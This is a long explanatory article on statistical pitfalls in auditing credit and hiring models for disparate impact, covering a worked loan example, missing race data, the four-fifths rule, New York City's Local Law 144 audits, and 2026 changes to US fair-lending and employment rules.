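# Statistical pitfalls in auditing deployed models for disparate outcomes

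## What a disparate impact audit measures and why group data are often missing

An outcome audit compares the results that a decision process produces for different groups of people. For example, a bank might compare the shares of Black and White applicants that its credit model approves. The auditor needs to know each person's group and the decision they received, but not how the model works. Regulators, plaintiffs and companies audit deployed models largely because of disparate impact, a doctrine in United States law under which a neutral rule can be unlawful if it harms one group more than another without sufficient justification.

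The doctrine began in employment law with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests for its better jobs. The requirements applied to everyone, but they excluded Black workers at a much higher rate, and the company could not show that they were related to doing the work. Disparate treatment, by contrast, means deciding differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination. For example, a lender commits disparate treatment if it requires a higher credit score from Black applicants than from White ones. Requiring the same score from everyone is not disparate treatment, but it may still have a disparate impact.

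### Rates, ratios and a loan example

The basic quantity is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of a comparison group, usually the group with the highest rate. A ratio of 1 means the two groups have the same selection rate, and the further it falls below 1, the wider the gap.

Suppose a lender's model has decided 10,000 loan applications. Because the example is invented, we know every applicant's true race and can check any method of estimating the racial gap in decisions against the true gap.

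| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Approvals | 4,800 | 900 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 45% |

The impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, and the difference in approval rates is 15 percentage points. If the model approved Black applicants at the White rate, 1,200 of them would get loans instead of 900.

Even with every label right, these 10,000 applications are only one draw from the stream of people who might have applied. The standard error measures how far a figure computed from such a draw typically lies from the figure that the same process would give over an unlimited number of applicants. For the difference between two selection rates p₁ and p₂, in groups of size n₁ and n₂, the formula is

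SE = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ].

With the lender's numbers, this comes to √(0.000030 + 0.000124), or about 1.2 percentage points, so the 15-point gap is about twelve standard errors. The smaller group, the 2,000 Black applicants, contributes 80% of the sum under the root. A small lender with the same approval rates but only 80 White and 20 Black applicants would have a standard error of 12.4 points, and its 15-point gap could easily be due to chance.

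### From a measured gap to an unlawful one

A gap in outcomes between groups is not by itself illegal. Courts assess a disparate impact claim in three stages, and an audit supplies evidence for only some of them.

The person bringing the claim has to show a disparity and connect it to a particular practice. The lender or employer can then defend the practice with a business justification. If the justification holds, the challenger can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, which is another model or policy that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. The official commentary on Regulation B, the main federal rule on credit discrimination, compressed all of this into one sentence for decades. As NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) records, a creditor could keep a practice with a disproportionate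 effect if it met a "legitimate business need" that less disparate means could not reasonably serve as well. (The NCLC is the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the recent changes.)

In the loan example, a challenger would cite the ratio of 0.75 and identify the credit model, or one of its inputs, as the cause. The lender would respond with evidence that the model predicts default. The challenger might then present a second model that predicts default about as well and approves more Black applicants. The outcome audit measures the disparity, and the parties can repeat it on the second model. The audit provides almost no evidence about the lender's justification, because an impact ratio does not measure whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

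When the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in housing, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), it also limited them. According to a lawyer's opinion piece in National Mortgage Professional, *Marketing AI Is Where The Fair-Housing Bodies Are Buried* (2026), plaintiffs must identify a specific policy and meet a "robust causality" requirement at the outset of the case. A lender's raw approval gap, with no policy tied to it, is therefore a weak basis for a claim, however small its standard error.

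### Why the group column is often empty

The calculations above require each applicant's race, which American lenders mostly do not have outside mortgages. Regulation B generally bars creditors from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The rule is meant to make it harder for loan officers to act on an applicant's race, but without that information neither the lender nor anyone else can check the results for racial disparities.

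Mortgages are the main exception to the ban on collecting group data. For loans to buy or refinance a main home, federal rules require lenders to ask applicants for this information so that regulators can monitor outcomes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's page on Regulation B, *12 CFR Part 1002*, lists both the ban and the duty to collect. A narrow allowance also lets lenders gather the information to test themselves. The bureau rewrote other parts of the regulation in 2026 but, as NCLC notes, did not change the provisions on what creditors may and must request, so credit card issuers have no more group data than before.

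Lending to small businesses was supposed to become a second exception. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires lenders to collect demographic data from small firms that apply for credit, and the bureau wrote a broad rule to implement it in 2023. On 1 May 2026 it narrowed that rule. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* (2026), the rule now applies to lenders that make at least 1,000 loans a year instead of 100, and defines a "small" business as one with revenue of up to $1 million instead of $5 million. The CFPB (2026) set a compliance date of 1 January 2028. Lenders still covered will no longer report prices or reasons for denial, which an auditor would want in order to compare similar applicants. They will also record race in broad categories only, so the data will not show a gap that affects one ethnic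 group within a category.

When lenders do ask about race, some applicants decline to answer. If the applicant applies in person, a mortgage lender must then record race based on appearance or surname, but if the applicant declines online, the field can stay blank. Even the best American lending data therefore combine self-reported race, lenders' guesses and missing values. The missing values can distort an audit if people who decline differ from people who answer. Suppose 400 of the 2,000 Black applicants in the loan example leave the question blank, and the lender approved 240 of them. Among the 1,600 who answered, 660 got loans, a rate of 41%, so the measured impact ratio falls from 0.75 to 0.69 although the model has not changed.

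Larger private employers, by contrast, have had to report the race and sex of their workforce by type of job to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) since 1966, on a form called the EEO-1. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the form, along with five related reports from unions, apprenticeship programmes, state and local governments, schools and universities. The commission's preliminary view is that making every large employer sort its staff by race, with no allegation of discrimination against any of them, is not "narrowly tailored", the constitutional standard that courts apply to racial classifications by government. It also contends that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate against workers outside the minority categories, and that the burden outweighs any marginal benefit. It would still request records from individual employers when investigating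 charges.

The loss would affect outcome audits less than it might seem, because the EEO-1 counts people who already have jobs. An auditor can't compute a hiring model's selection rate from it without separate data on who applied. However, the reports from unions and apprenticeship programmes do include applicants, and the proposal would also end the duty to keep the records behind all six forms.

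In Europe the obstacle is data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and some other characteristics unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. The prohibition does not cover sex or age, so a European auditor can usually compare men with women more easily than one ethnic group with another. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 added an exception for audits, which lets providers of high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring of individuals, process data in the prohibited categories where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. The provider may not pass the data to others and must delete them once it has corrected the bias. In November 2025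 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The rules for a European audit therefore depend on which version of the act is in force at the time.

Auditors who lack data on race usually estimate it from other information, called a proxy. The most common method in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses surname and address.

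### The law in December 2026

Federal agencies moved away from disparate impact during 2026. The largest step for lending came on 22 April, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule amending Regulation B. The regulation implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the 1974 law against credit discrimination, and had recognised disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test". Under the amended regulation, in force since 21 July, ECOA contains no such test. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

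Disparate treatment remains unlawful under ECOA. It also remains unlawful for a lender to deliberately design or apply a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected attribute, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that a claim now needs evidence of intent, such as emails and other documents. An outcome audit might still prompt someone to look for those documents, but the bureau would no longer recognise a case based only on a gap in outcomes.

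Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington on 27 May, together with the community-lending group Rise Economy and two firms whose business is disparity testing, BLDS and SolasAI. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, points out that the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, so it binds lenders now. The last brief in that case is due on 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in Boston on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the plaintiffs' side.

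Housing has its own statute, the Fair Housing Act of 1968, and its own regulator, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). On 14 January, HUD (2026) proposed to delete all its disparate impact regulations and leave the subject to the courts. A coalition of 24 state attorneys general objected (Maryland Attorney General, 2026). The regulations were still in effect in mid-June, and on 10 August HUD (2026) published another document in the same rulemaking. Deleting the regulations would not end the disparate impact doctrine, because *Inclusive Communities* rests on the statute.

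The Justice Department also removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money in December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Transportation Department rescinded part of its own rules in June 2026, Claims Journal reported in *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

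Disparate impact rules for employment are harder to change by regulation because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued two opinions, on 9 and 12 June 2026. According to de Kervor and Levine (2026), the first found the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. National Law Review's *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026) stresses that this is only an opinion. The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, the 1978 federal manual for checking hiring procedures.

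### The case for the rollback and the case against

Supporters of the CFPB's rule start with the wording of ECOA. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court tied disparate impact to laws whose text refers to the consequences of actions and not only to the mindset of the actor. The Fair Housing Act forbids a landlord to "otherwise make unavailable" a dwelling because of race, a phrase that can describe a consequence. ECOA has no comparable phrase, and according to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Court's conservative majority may well agree with the bureau.

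An earlier post by Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) also welcomed the rule for practical reasons, because lenders had faced scrutiny without any intent to discriminate or any clearly defined violation, which made them wary of new underwriting models. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, which HUD quotes in its proposal, goes further and describes disparate impact as a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" that arises from any difference in outcomes. Mortgage lenders add that the surest way to avoid liability for a gap is to consider race when making loans, which federal law forbids.

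In response to the textual argument, NCLC points out that the Senate report on the 1976 version of ECOA expressly cited *Griggs*, that regulators under presidents of both parties read the law the same way for almost 50 years, and that Congress amended it several times without objecting to that reading. Critics also worry about detection, because a model trained on past loans can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, and there may be no email or other record showing intent. Consumer advocates told the bureau that such cases will become more common as lenders rely on AI.

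The bureau seems to have the better argument on the statute's wording, and the critics on its legislative history. Courts defer to neither, because since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) judges decide for themselves what a statute means. Both sides cite that decision, HUD to explain why its own regulations carry little weight and NCLC to explain how a court could reject the CFPB's reading. The claim of an "insurmountable presumption" is less convincing, because under the old test a lender with a sound justification won unless somebody produced a better alternative. Defending a sound model still costs money, however, and a careless audit can force a lender to do so over a gap that does not exist, or just as easily hide a real one.

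### What remains, and where the data are

Federal law still allows disparate impact claims over jobs and over credit secured by a home, including refinancing and home equity loans. For credit cards, car loans and unsecured personal loans, such claims now depend mainly on the states. NCLC counts California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among those with strong statutes, and Maryland added discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in 2026. A similar effort stalled in Delaware, according to the *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a trade association of consumer lenders. On 17 September, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance that they will keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment, according to Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026). State and local agencies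 do part of this work with federal money, and sixteen attorneys general won relief in September from new conditions on that funding, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Full Victory in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration's Attack* (2026).

New Jersey has gone furthest on the statistics. Its Division on Civil Rights adopted a detailed disparate impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes the association's complaints. According to the association, the rule lets a challenger rely on national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, without showing that the gap is large or statistically meaningful. The association also says that in housing and home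 lending, the business must prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed. No judge had ruled when Romero wrote. If the association's account is accurate, a plaintiff in New Jersey can skip many of the statistical checks an auditor would consider basic.

Both the legal claim available and the quality of the data depend on the type of loan. If the 10,000 applications in the loan example are for mortgages, the lender has recorded most applicants' race and a federal disparate impact claim is possible. If they are for personal loans, the lender generally may not ask about race, so the parties will be arguing over a ratio computed from guesses about it, and the claim has to come under state law.

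### Four ways to get the ratio wrong

The true ratio in the example is 0.75, but an auditor's estimate can differ from it for four broad reasons. The most familiar is chance. The standard error measures the typical size of chance error, which shrinks as the auditor collects more applications.

A larger sample does not correct wrong group labels. If a proxy places some White applicants in the Black group and some Black applicants in the White group, a million records will give a very precise estimate of the difference between two mixed groups, rather than the difference between Black and White applicants.

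Aggregate results can mislead even when the group labels are perfect. A lender's overall gap may come from one product or one branch, or from Black and White applicants applying for different kinds of loan. The pooled ratio can then differ from the ratio inside every branch, and the auditor has to decide which comparison answers the audit's question.

The remaining error is selecting among many analyses or models. An auditor who tries a dozen definitions of approval and reports the widest gap tends to overstate the disparity. A developer who trains several hundred models and keeps the one with the best impact ratio on a single set of applicants tends to understate it, because part of that model's advantage was luck and will not carry over to new applicants.

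## Choosing the outcome, the pool of people and the records to count

We got an impact ratio of 0.75 in the loan example by taking approval as the outcome and counting everyone who applied. In a real audit, neither choice is obvious, and a different choice can change the ratio more than sampling error would.

### Which decision to measure

Lenders and employers usually decide in stages. Suppose the model only screens the applications, the lender's staff then decide on those that pass, and the final totals are the same as before.

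| | White applicants | Black applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 8,000 | 2,000 | |
| Passed the model's screen | 6,400 (80%) | 1,500 (75%) | 0.94 |
| Won staff approval, of those who passed | 4,800 (75%) | 900 (60%) | 0.80 |
| Won approval, of all who applied | 4,800 (60%) | 900 (45%) | 0.75 |

The stage ratios multiply, so an audit of the model alone would report a ratio of 0.94, and an audit of the whole process would report 0.75. Both are correct. The 0.94 is relevant to a legal claim against the model, since a challenger has to connect the gap to a particular practice, while the 0.75 describes what happened to the applicants. Small gaps also compound, so that five stages with a ratio of 0.95 each give an overall ratio of 0.77. The table doesn't show whether the model or the staff caused the gap at the second stage, because staff who see the model's score may be following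 it.

Lenders test the models closest to the consumer most thoroughly, according to interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors in American finance in *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026). A model further back, such as one that estimates incomes for other models to use, may get a lighter check, even though its mistakes affect the approval rate.

### Who counts as an applicant

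The lender can influence how many people apply, which is the denominator of the selection rate. Raghavan and Kim note in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the federal Uniform Guidelines recognised this problem in 1978. Special recruitment can bring in more applicants from a disadvantaged group, and discrimination can discourage its members from applying.

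Suppose the lender's staff talk 500 Black customers out of applying, all of whom the model would have rejected. The model now approves 900 of 1,500 Black applicants, or 60%, and the ratio rises to 1.00 without anyone gaining a loan. Suppose instead that the lender advertises in Black neighbourhoods and attracts 500 more Black applicants, of whom the model approves 150. The Black approval rate drops to 42% and the ratio to 0.70, although 150 more Black applicants get loans.

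The lender's decision records would not show either change. An auditor could look for one by comparing the applicants with outside figures, such as the area's population. This is the best argument for the census benchmarks that mortgage bankers are opposing in New Jersey, but a census also counts people who never wanted a loan.

Whether to count unfinished applications is another judgement call. If the lender recorded 300 of its Black denials and 400 of its White denials as "incomplete", leaving them out would raise the ratio to 0.84. That might be reasonable if these applicants lost interest, but it would hide part of the problem if staff helped White applicants with their paperwork and left Black applicants to manage alone. Counting repeat applications can lower the ratio. If 200 rejected Black applicants each reapplied and were rejected again, an auditor who counted applications instead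 of people would get 0.68.

### Approvals or denials

If a lender approves 95% of one group and 98% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.97, which is close to parity. The ratio of denial rates, 5% to 2%, is 2.5. The difference is 3 percentage points in both cases, but the ratio changes because it depends on how common the chosen outcome is.

An approval ratio is therefore a poor way to detect disparities in products that nearly everyone gets. If the comparison group's approval rate is 98%, the ratio falls below the usual warning level of 0.8 only when the other group's denial rate exceeds 21.6%, almost eleven times the comparison group's 2%. For a job that few applicants get, the ratio of hiring rates shows a disparity more clearly than the ratio of rejection rates. Hiring rates of 2% and 3% give a ratio of 0.67, while the rejection rates of 98% and 97% are almost equal.

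The odds ratio avoids this problem. The odds of approval are p/(1 − p), where p is the approval rate, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. With approval rates of 95% and 98%, it is 19/49, or 0.39, for approvals and the inverse, 49/19, or 2.58, for denials. But people misread odds ratios. The odds ratio in the loan example is 0.55, and a reader could easily conclude that Black applicants are about half as likely to get a loan, when they are three quarters as likely. It seems safer to publish the rates themselves, since readers can calculate the other measures from them.

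### Why error rates are hard to compare

Selection rates don't measure whether decisions were right, so an auditor might prefer to compare error rates, such as the share of creditworthy applicants the model rejects. However, the lender only learns whether someone repays after lending to them. Of the 2,000 Black applicants, 1,100 got no loan, so nobody knows how many of them would have repaid.

Suppose 810 Black and 4,320 White borrowers repay, which is 90% of those approved in each group. If 40% of the denied applicants in each group would also have repaid, the model approved 65% of creditworthy Black applicants and 77% of creditworthy White applicants. If instead 20% of denied Black applicants and 60% of denied White applicants would have repaid, those approval rates become 79% and 69%, which reverses the gap. The lender's records are equally consistent with both assumptions.

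Comparing repayment among approved borrowers avoids the missing results for rejected applicants, but a gap in repayment rates doesn't show that the groups faced different cut-offs. Even with one cut-off for everybody, one group's borrowers can repay more often because more of them were far above it.

Raghavan and Kim see more room for such measures before deployment, when developers have information that an auditor lacks afterwards. This helps less in lending, because the development data also tend to come from people who got loans. A lender can collect the missing data by approving a small random sample of the applicants its model would reject, though this will lead to some extra defaults.

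### When people leave the race question blank

Blank race fields lowered the measured ratio to 0.69 in the earlier example, but they can also raise it. Suppose approved Black applicants are more willing than denied ones to state their race, perhaps because the lender asks after announcing its decision. Of the 900 approved, 700 state their race, and of the 1,100 denied, 500 do. Among white applicants, 75% state their race whether they are approved or denied.

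If an auditor drops the blanks, the approval rate is 58% for Black applicants (700 of 1,200) and 60% for White applicants (3,600 of 6,000). The ratio of the two rates is 0.97, so the gap nearly disappears.

The size of the error follows from a short formula. If p is a group's true approval rate, p′ the measured one, a the share of approved applicants who answer and d the share of denied applicants who answer, then

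p′/(1 − p′) = [p/(1 − p)] × (a/d).

For the Black applicants, a/d is 0.78/0.45, or 1.71, so their odds of approval appear to be 1.40 instead of 0.82. Apart from chance error, the bias depends only on a/d, so even a 30% response rate causes none if approved and denied applicants respond equally often. A 90% response rate can still mislead if they don't. For example, if the 200 Black applicants who didn't respond had all been denied, and White applicants responded as before, the measured ratio would be 0.83.

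The lender does know what it decided about the people of unknown race, which allows a partial check. It approved 1,400 of the 2,800 non-responders, or 50%, compared with 60% of those who answered. A difference that large should worry an auditor, although it does not show which group the non-responders belong to.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City had to settle most of these questions in a legal rule. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers to screen candidates with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for disparate impact by race and sex within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The law does not require employers to act on a bad result, although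 other discrimination laws still apply.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, using the formulas in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the usual impact ratio, always with the most selected category as the comparison group. For a tool that scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of the category that scores above the median of the whole sample. In both cases, the auditor calculates the ratios separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

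The selection rate covers only the tool's own stage, even if the employer makes the final choice later. Its denominator includes only people who applied for a specific job. According to DCWP's official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not apply when an employer uses a tool to search a bank of résumés or invite applications. A tool that determines who hears about a job therefore needs no audit, though it affects who is counted in every later ratio.

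The median is a convenient cut-off, but few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and their scores follow bell curves of the same width, with the men's average a fifth of a standard deviation higher. About 54% of the men and 46% of the women score above the median, so an audit using that cut-off would report a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, it interviews about 6% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.66.

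Dividing by the selection rate of the most selected group can exaggerate disparities when there are many small groups, because the highest rate is partly luck. If 14 groups of 50 people all had a true selection rate of 50%, chance alone would typically put the top group near 62% and the bottom one near 38%, a ratio of about 0.6.

To deal with small groups, the rule lets the auditor omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary still gives the category's size and rate. A percentage is an odd test, since the ratio's reliability depends on the number of people. In a file of a million applicants, the exemption covers groups of almost 20,000. DCWP's example of a scoring tool has 168 applicants, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, who make up 2.4% and so are not exempt. Three of the four scored above the median, which gives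 them an impact ratio of 1.00. If one of those three had not scored above the median, the ratio would be 0.67.

Auditors may pool records from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool, and the rule sets no minimum contribution. The records can cover different types of job. A bank could therefore publish figures that come almost entirely from retailers with a different pass mark. Pooling can also reverse the direction of a gap between groups.

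An auditor may use test data if there is too little real data for a "statistically significant bias audit". DCWP has not set a standard for significance or requirements for the test data. The phrase also misuses "significant", which describes a result and not a data set.

The ratios exclude people whose race or sex is unknown. The auditor must state how many there are but need not state how the tool treated them. In the loan example, such a summary would give a ratio of 0.97 and a count of 2,800 unknowns, but it would not show that the unknowns had a lower approval rate.

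DCWP also forbids audits from using "imputed or inferred data", so employers may not guess missing demographic details. This ban appears in the official answers, while the rule itself does not mention inference. The ban keeps proxy errors out of audits, but an employer without demographic records has to use other employers' data or test data, which may reveal less about its own hiring than a rough proxy would.

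In August 2026, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city's page on the law, still pointed to the 2023 rule. That rule takes its categories from the EEO-1, the federal form that the EEOC now proposes to abolish, so the city may eventually need its own list of categories.

### What employers have published

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators acted as job seekers and checked 391 employers about five months after enforcement began. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices about automated tools from 13.

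These figures do not give a rate of violations, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets these conditions. An employer with no audit online may have no tool that the law covers, or may have an audit that it prefers to keep private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

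A vendor's description can make a tool look as if the law doesn't cover it. The payroll company ADP, in its *Profile Relevance FAQ* (2026), presents its candidate ratings as only one tool among others. The law may still apply, because an employer can give the rating more weight than anything else.

Nearly all the ratios that the students found were above 0.8. Employers with worse results may not have disclosed them, as Wright and colleagues suggest. They put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and point out that a discrimination case can cost much more.

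In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations, and 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This result looks much worse than the earlier one partly because it counts audits with any low ratio, while the earlier study counted individual ratios. Gerchick and colleagues report that the earlier study had 386 ratios from 13 distinct reports, with 96% of the ratios above 0.8. The remaining 4% is about 15 low ratios, an average of more than one per report.

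Missing data were the larger problem. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some applicants, and in several the unknowns outnumbered everyone else. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far these people could change the results. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x applicants are of unknown group, then

s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x).

The lower limit assumes that all the unknowns belong to this group and failed, and the upper limit assumes that they all belong to it and succeeded. The researchers divided both limits by the reported rate of the most selected group and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that the unknowns had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%, but they thought this assumption was unlikely to hold.

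In the loan example, with 2,800 unknowns, the formula gives a range of 0.29 to 1.46 around the measured 0.97. The range contains the true 0.75, but it is so wide that it is consistent with almost any conclusion. If the auditor also knows that the lender approved exactly half of the unknowns, the range narrows to between 0.45 and 1.35. Partly for this reason, Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits publish results for the unknown group. The 70% figure measures how little the published audits can rule out, not the share of ratios that are really below 0.8.

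Sixteen percent of the reports used test data. One audit used scores from a random number generator, and another used data that produced the same selection rate for every group. Neither could have detected a disparity in the real tool. In audits of real records, pooling data across employers made it hard to tell whose hiring the figures described. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue contained some identical results, probably because they drew on the same analyses.

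Under the city's definition no impact ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits had at least one that did, usually because the auditor had chosen a different comparison group. Gerchick and colleagues had to exclude two tools, one of which detects plagiarism, because being "selected" by those tools is the bad outcome and a low ratio is therefore good for the group concerned.

### The review of enforcement

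In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company, reports that DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. It also reports that the department received two complaints in two years.

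The Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted, says that DCWP had particular trouble spotting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Relying on complaints makes these violations even harder to spot, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know was used.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which conducted the HireVue audits. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. By November 2026 DCWP had more money and staff and a more aggressive approach under a new commissioner, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Tougher enforcement may well produce more audits,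 but the 2023 rule still allows them to use the median as the cut-off and leave out how the tool treated people of unknown race.

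## Judging whether a gap matters: the four-fifths rule and significance tests

After calculating an impact ratio, an auditor must decide whether it is low enough to worry about. Most auditors use one of two checks. The four-fifths rule treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible disparate impact. A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. The same data can fail one check and pass the other because the rule concerns the size of the gap, while the test concerns the strength of the evidence for it.

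### Where the 0.8 came from

Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to guidance that California issued in 1972. They found no official explanation for the 80% threshold. According to one account they quote, it was a compromise between drafters who favoured 70% and others who favoured 90%. The drafters wanted to start with a statistical test, but they doubted that the state's enforcement staff could run one, so they chose a rule that needs only division.

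By 1974 the federal office that oversees government contractors was using the four-fifths rule to decide which employers to examine more closely. Four federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. At the time, the EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to choose among them.

Failing the rule can be expensive. If a hiring test has an "adverse impact", the Guidelines' term for disparate impact, the employer generally has to validate it, which means producing evidence that the test predicts or measures job performance. The Guidelines don't require validation for tests without an adverse impact.

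### The wording and its exceptions

The four-fifths rule is less strict than its name suggests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, enforcement agencies "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths "of the rate for the group with the highest rate" as evidence of adverse impact, and "generally" do not regard a higher rate that way. The official commentary, EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, gives an example with the same rates as our lender, in which an employer hires 60% of White applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The ratio of 0.75 indicates adverse impact. A group hired at 48%, exactly four-fifths of 60%, would pass.

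A gap that passes the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged members of the group from applying. The commentary gives the example of a ban on hiring people with arrest records that excludes 10% of Hispanic people nationally and 4% of non-Hispanic White people. The ratio of the shares still eligible is 0.94, but the agencies would find an adverse impact because the sample is large and the ban excludes Hispanic people two and a half times as often.

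The agencies may also excuse a gap that fails the four-fifths rule if it comes from small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual. When an employer picks 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, but the agencies would want more evidence, such as selection rates over a longer period. They also offer a check that needs no statistics. If an employer hires 16 of 80 White applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75. With one more Black hire and one fewer White hire, the Black selection rate would have been higher. According to the EEOC commentary, it is generally inappropriate to demand a validation study when a single swap would reverse the gap.

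The agencies look at the whole hiring process first and usually examine its stages only if the overall ratio fails. This order matters in the two-stage version of the loan example, where the model's ratio of 0.94 and the staff's ratio of exactly 0.80 would both pass, but the overall ratio of 0.75 fails.

### The plan to rescind the Guidelines

The EEOC is close to withdrawing the Guidelines. The legal groundwork is a 9 June opinion from the DOJ Office of Legal Counsel, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the Guidelines push employers to make decisions by race to avoid liability. The opinion objects less to the 0.8 threshold than to what follows from failing it. For one type of validation study, the Guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation, which the opinion calls overbearing.

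The opinion also argues that virtually every employment practice has some adverse impact on some group. This is true of raw gaps, because two groups almost never have identical selection rates. But the Guidelines use a threshold and a small-sample exception so that employers don't have to justify every raw gap. The DOJ Office of Legal Counsel still accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination.

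National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive part of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, without inviting public comment. Ending the duty to keep records on selection procedures is a separate step that requires a proposal and a comment period. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the rescission went to the White House for review, where it remained in October. News coverage up to early December mentions no final rule, so the EEOC seems to have missed its November target.

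OPM, the federal personnel office, has already removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations. The change took effect on 31 July and has little impact on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

Workers could still sue under Title VII after the rescission. Losing the 0.8 threshold would make little difference to them, because courts have mostly relied on significance tests.

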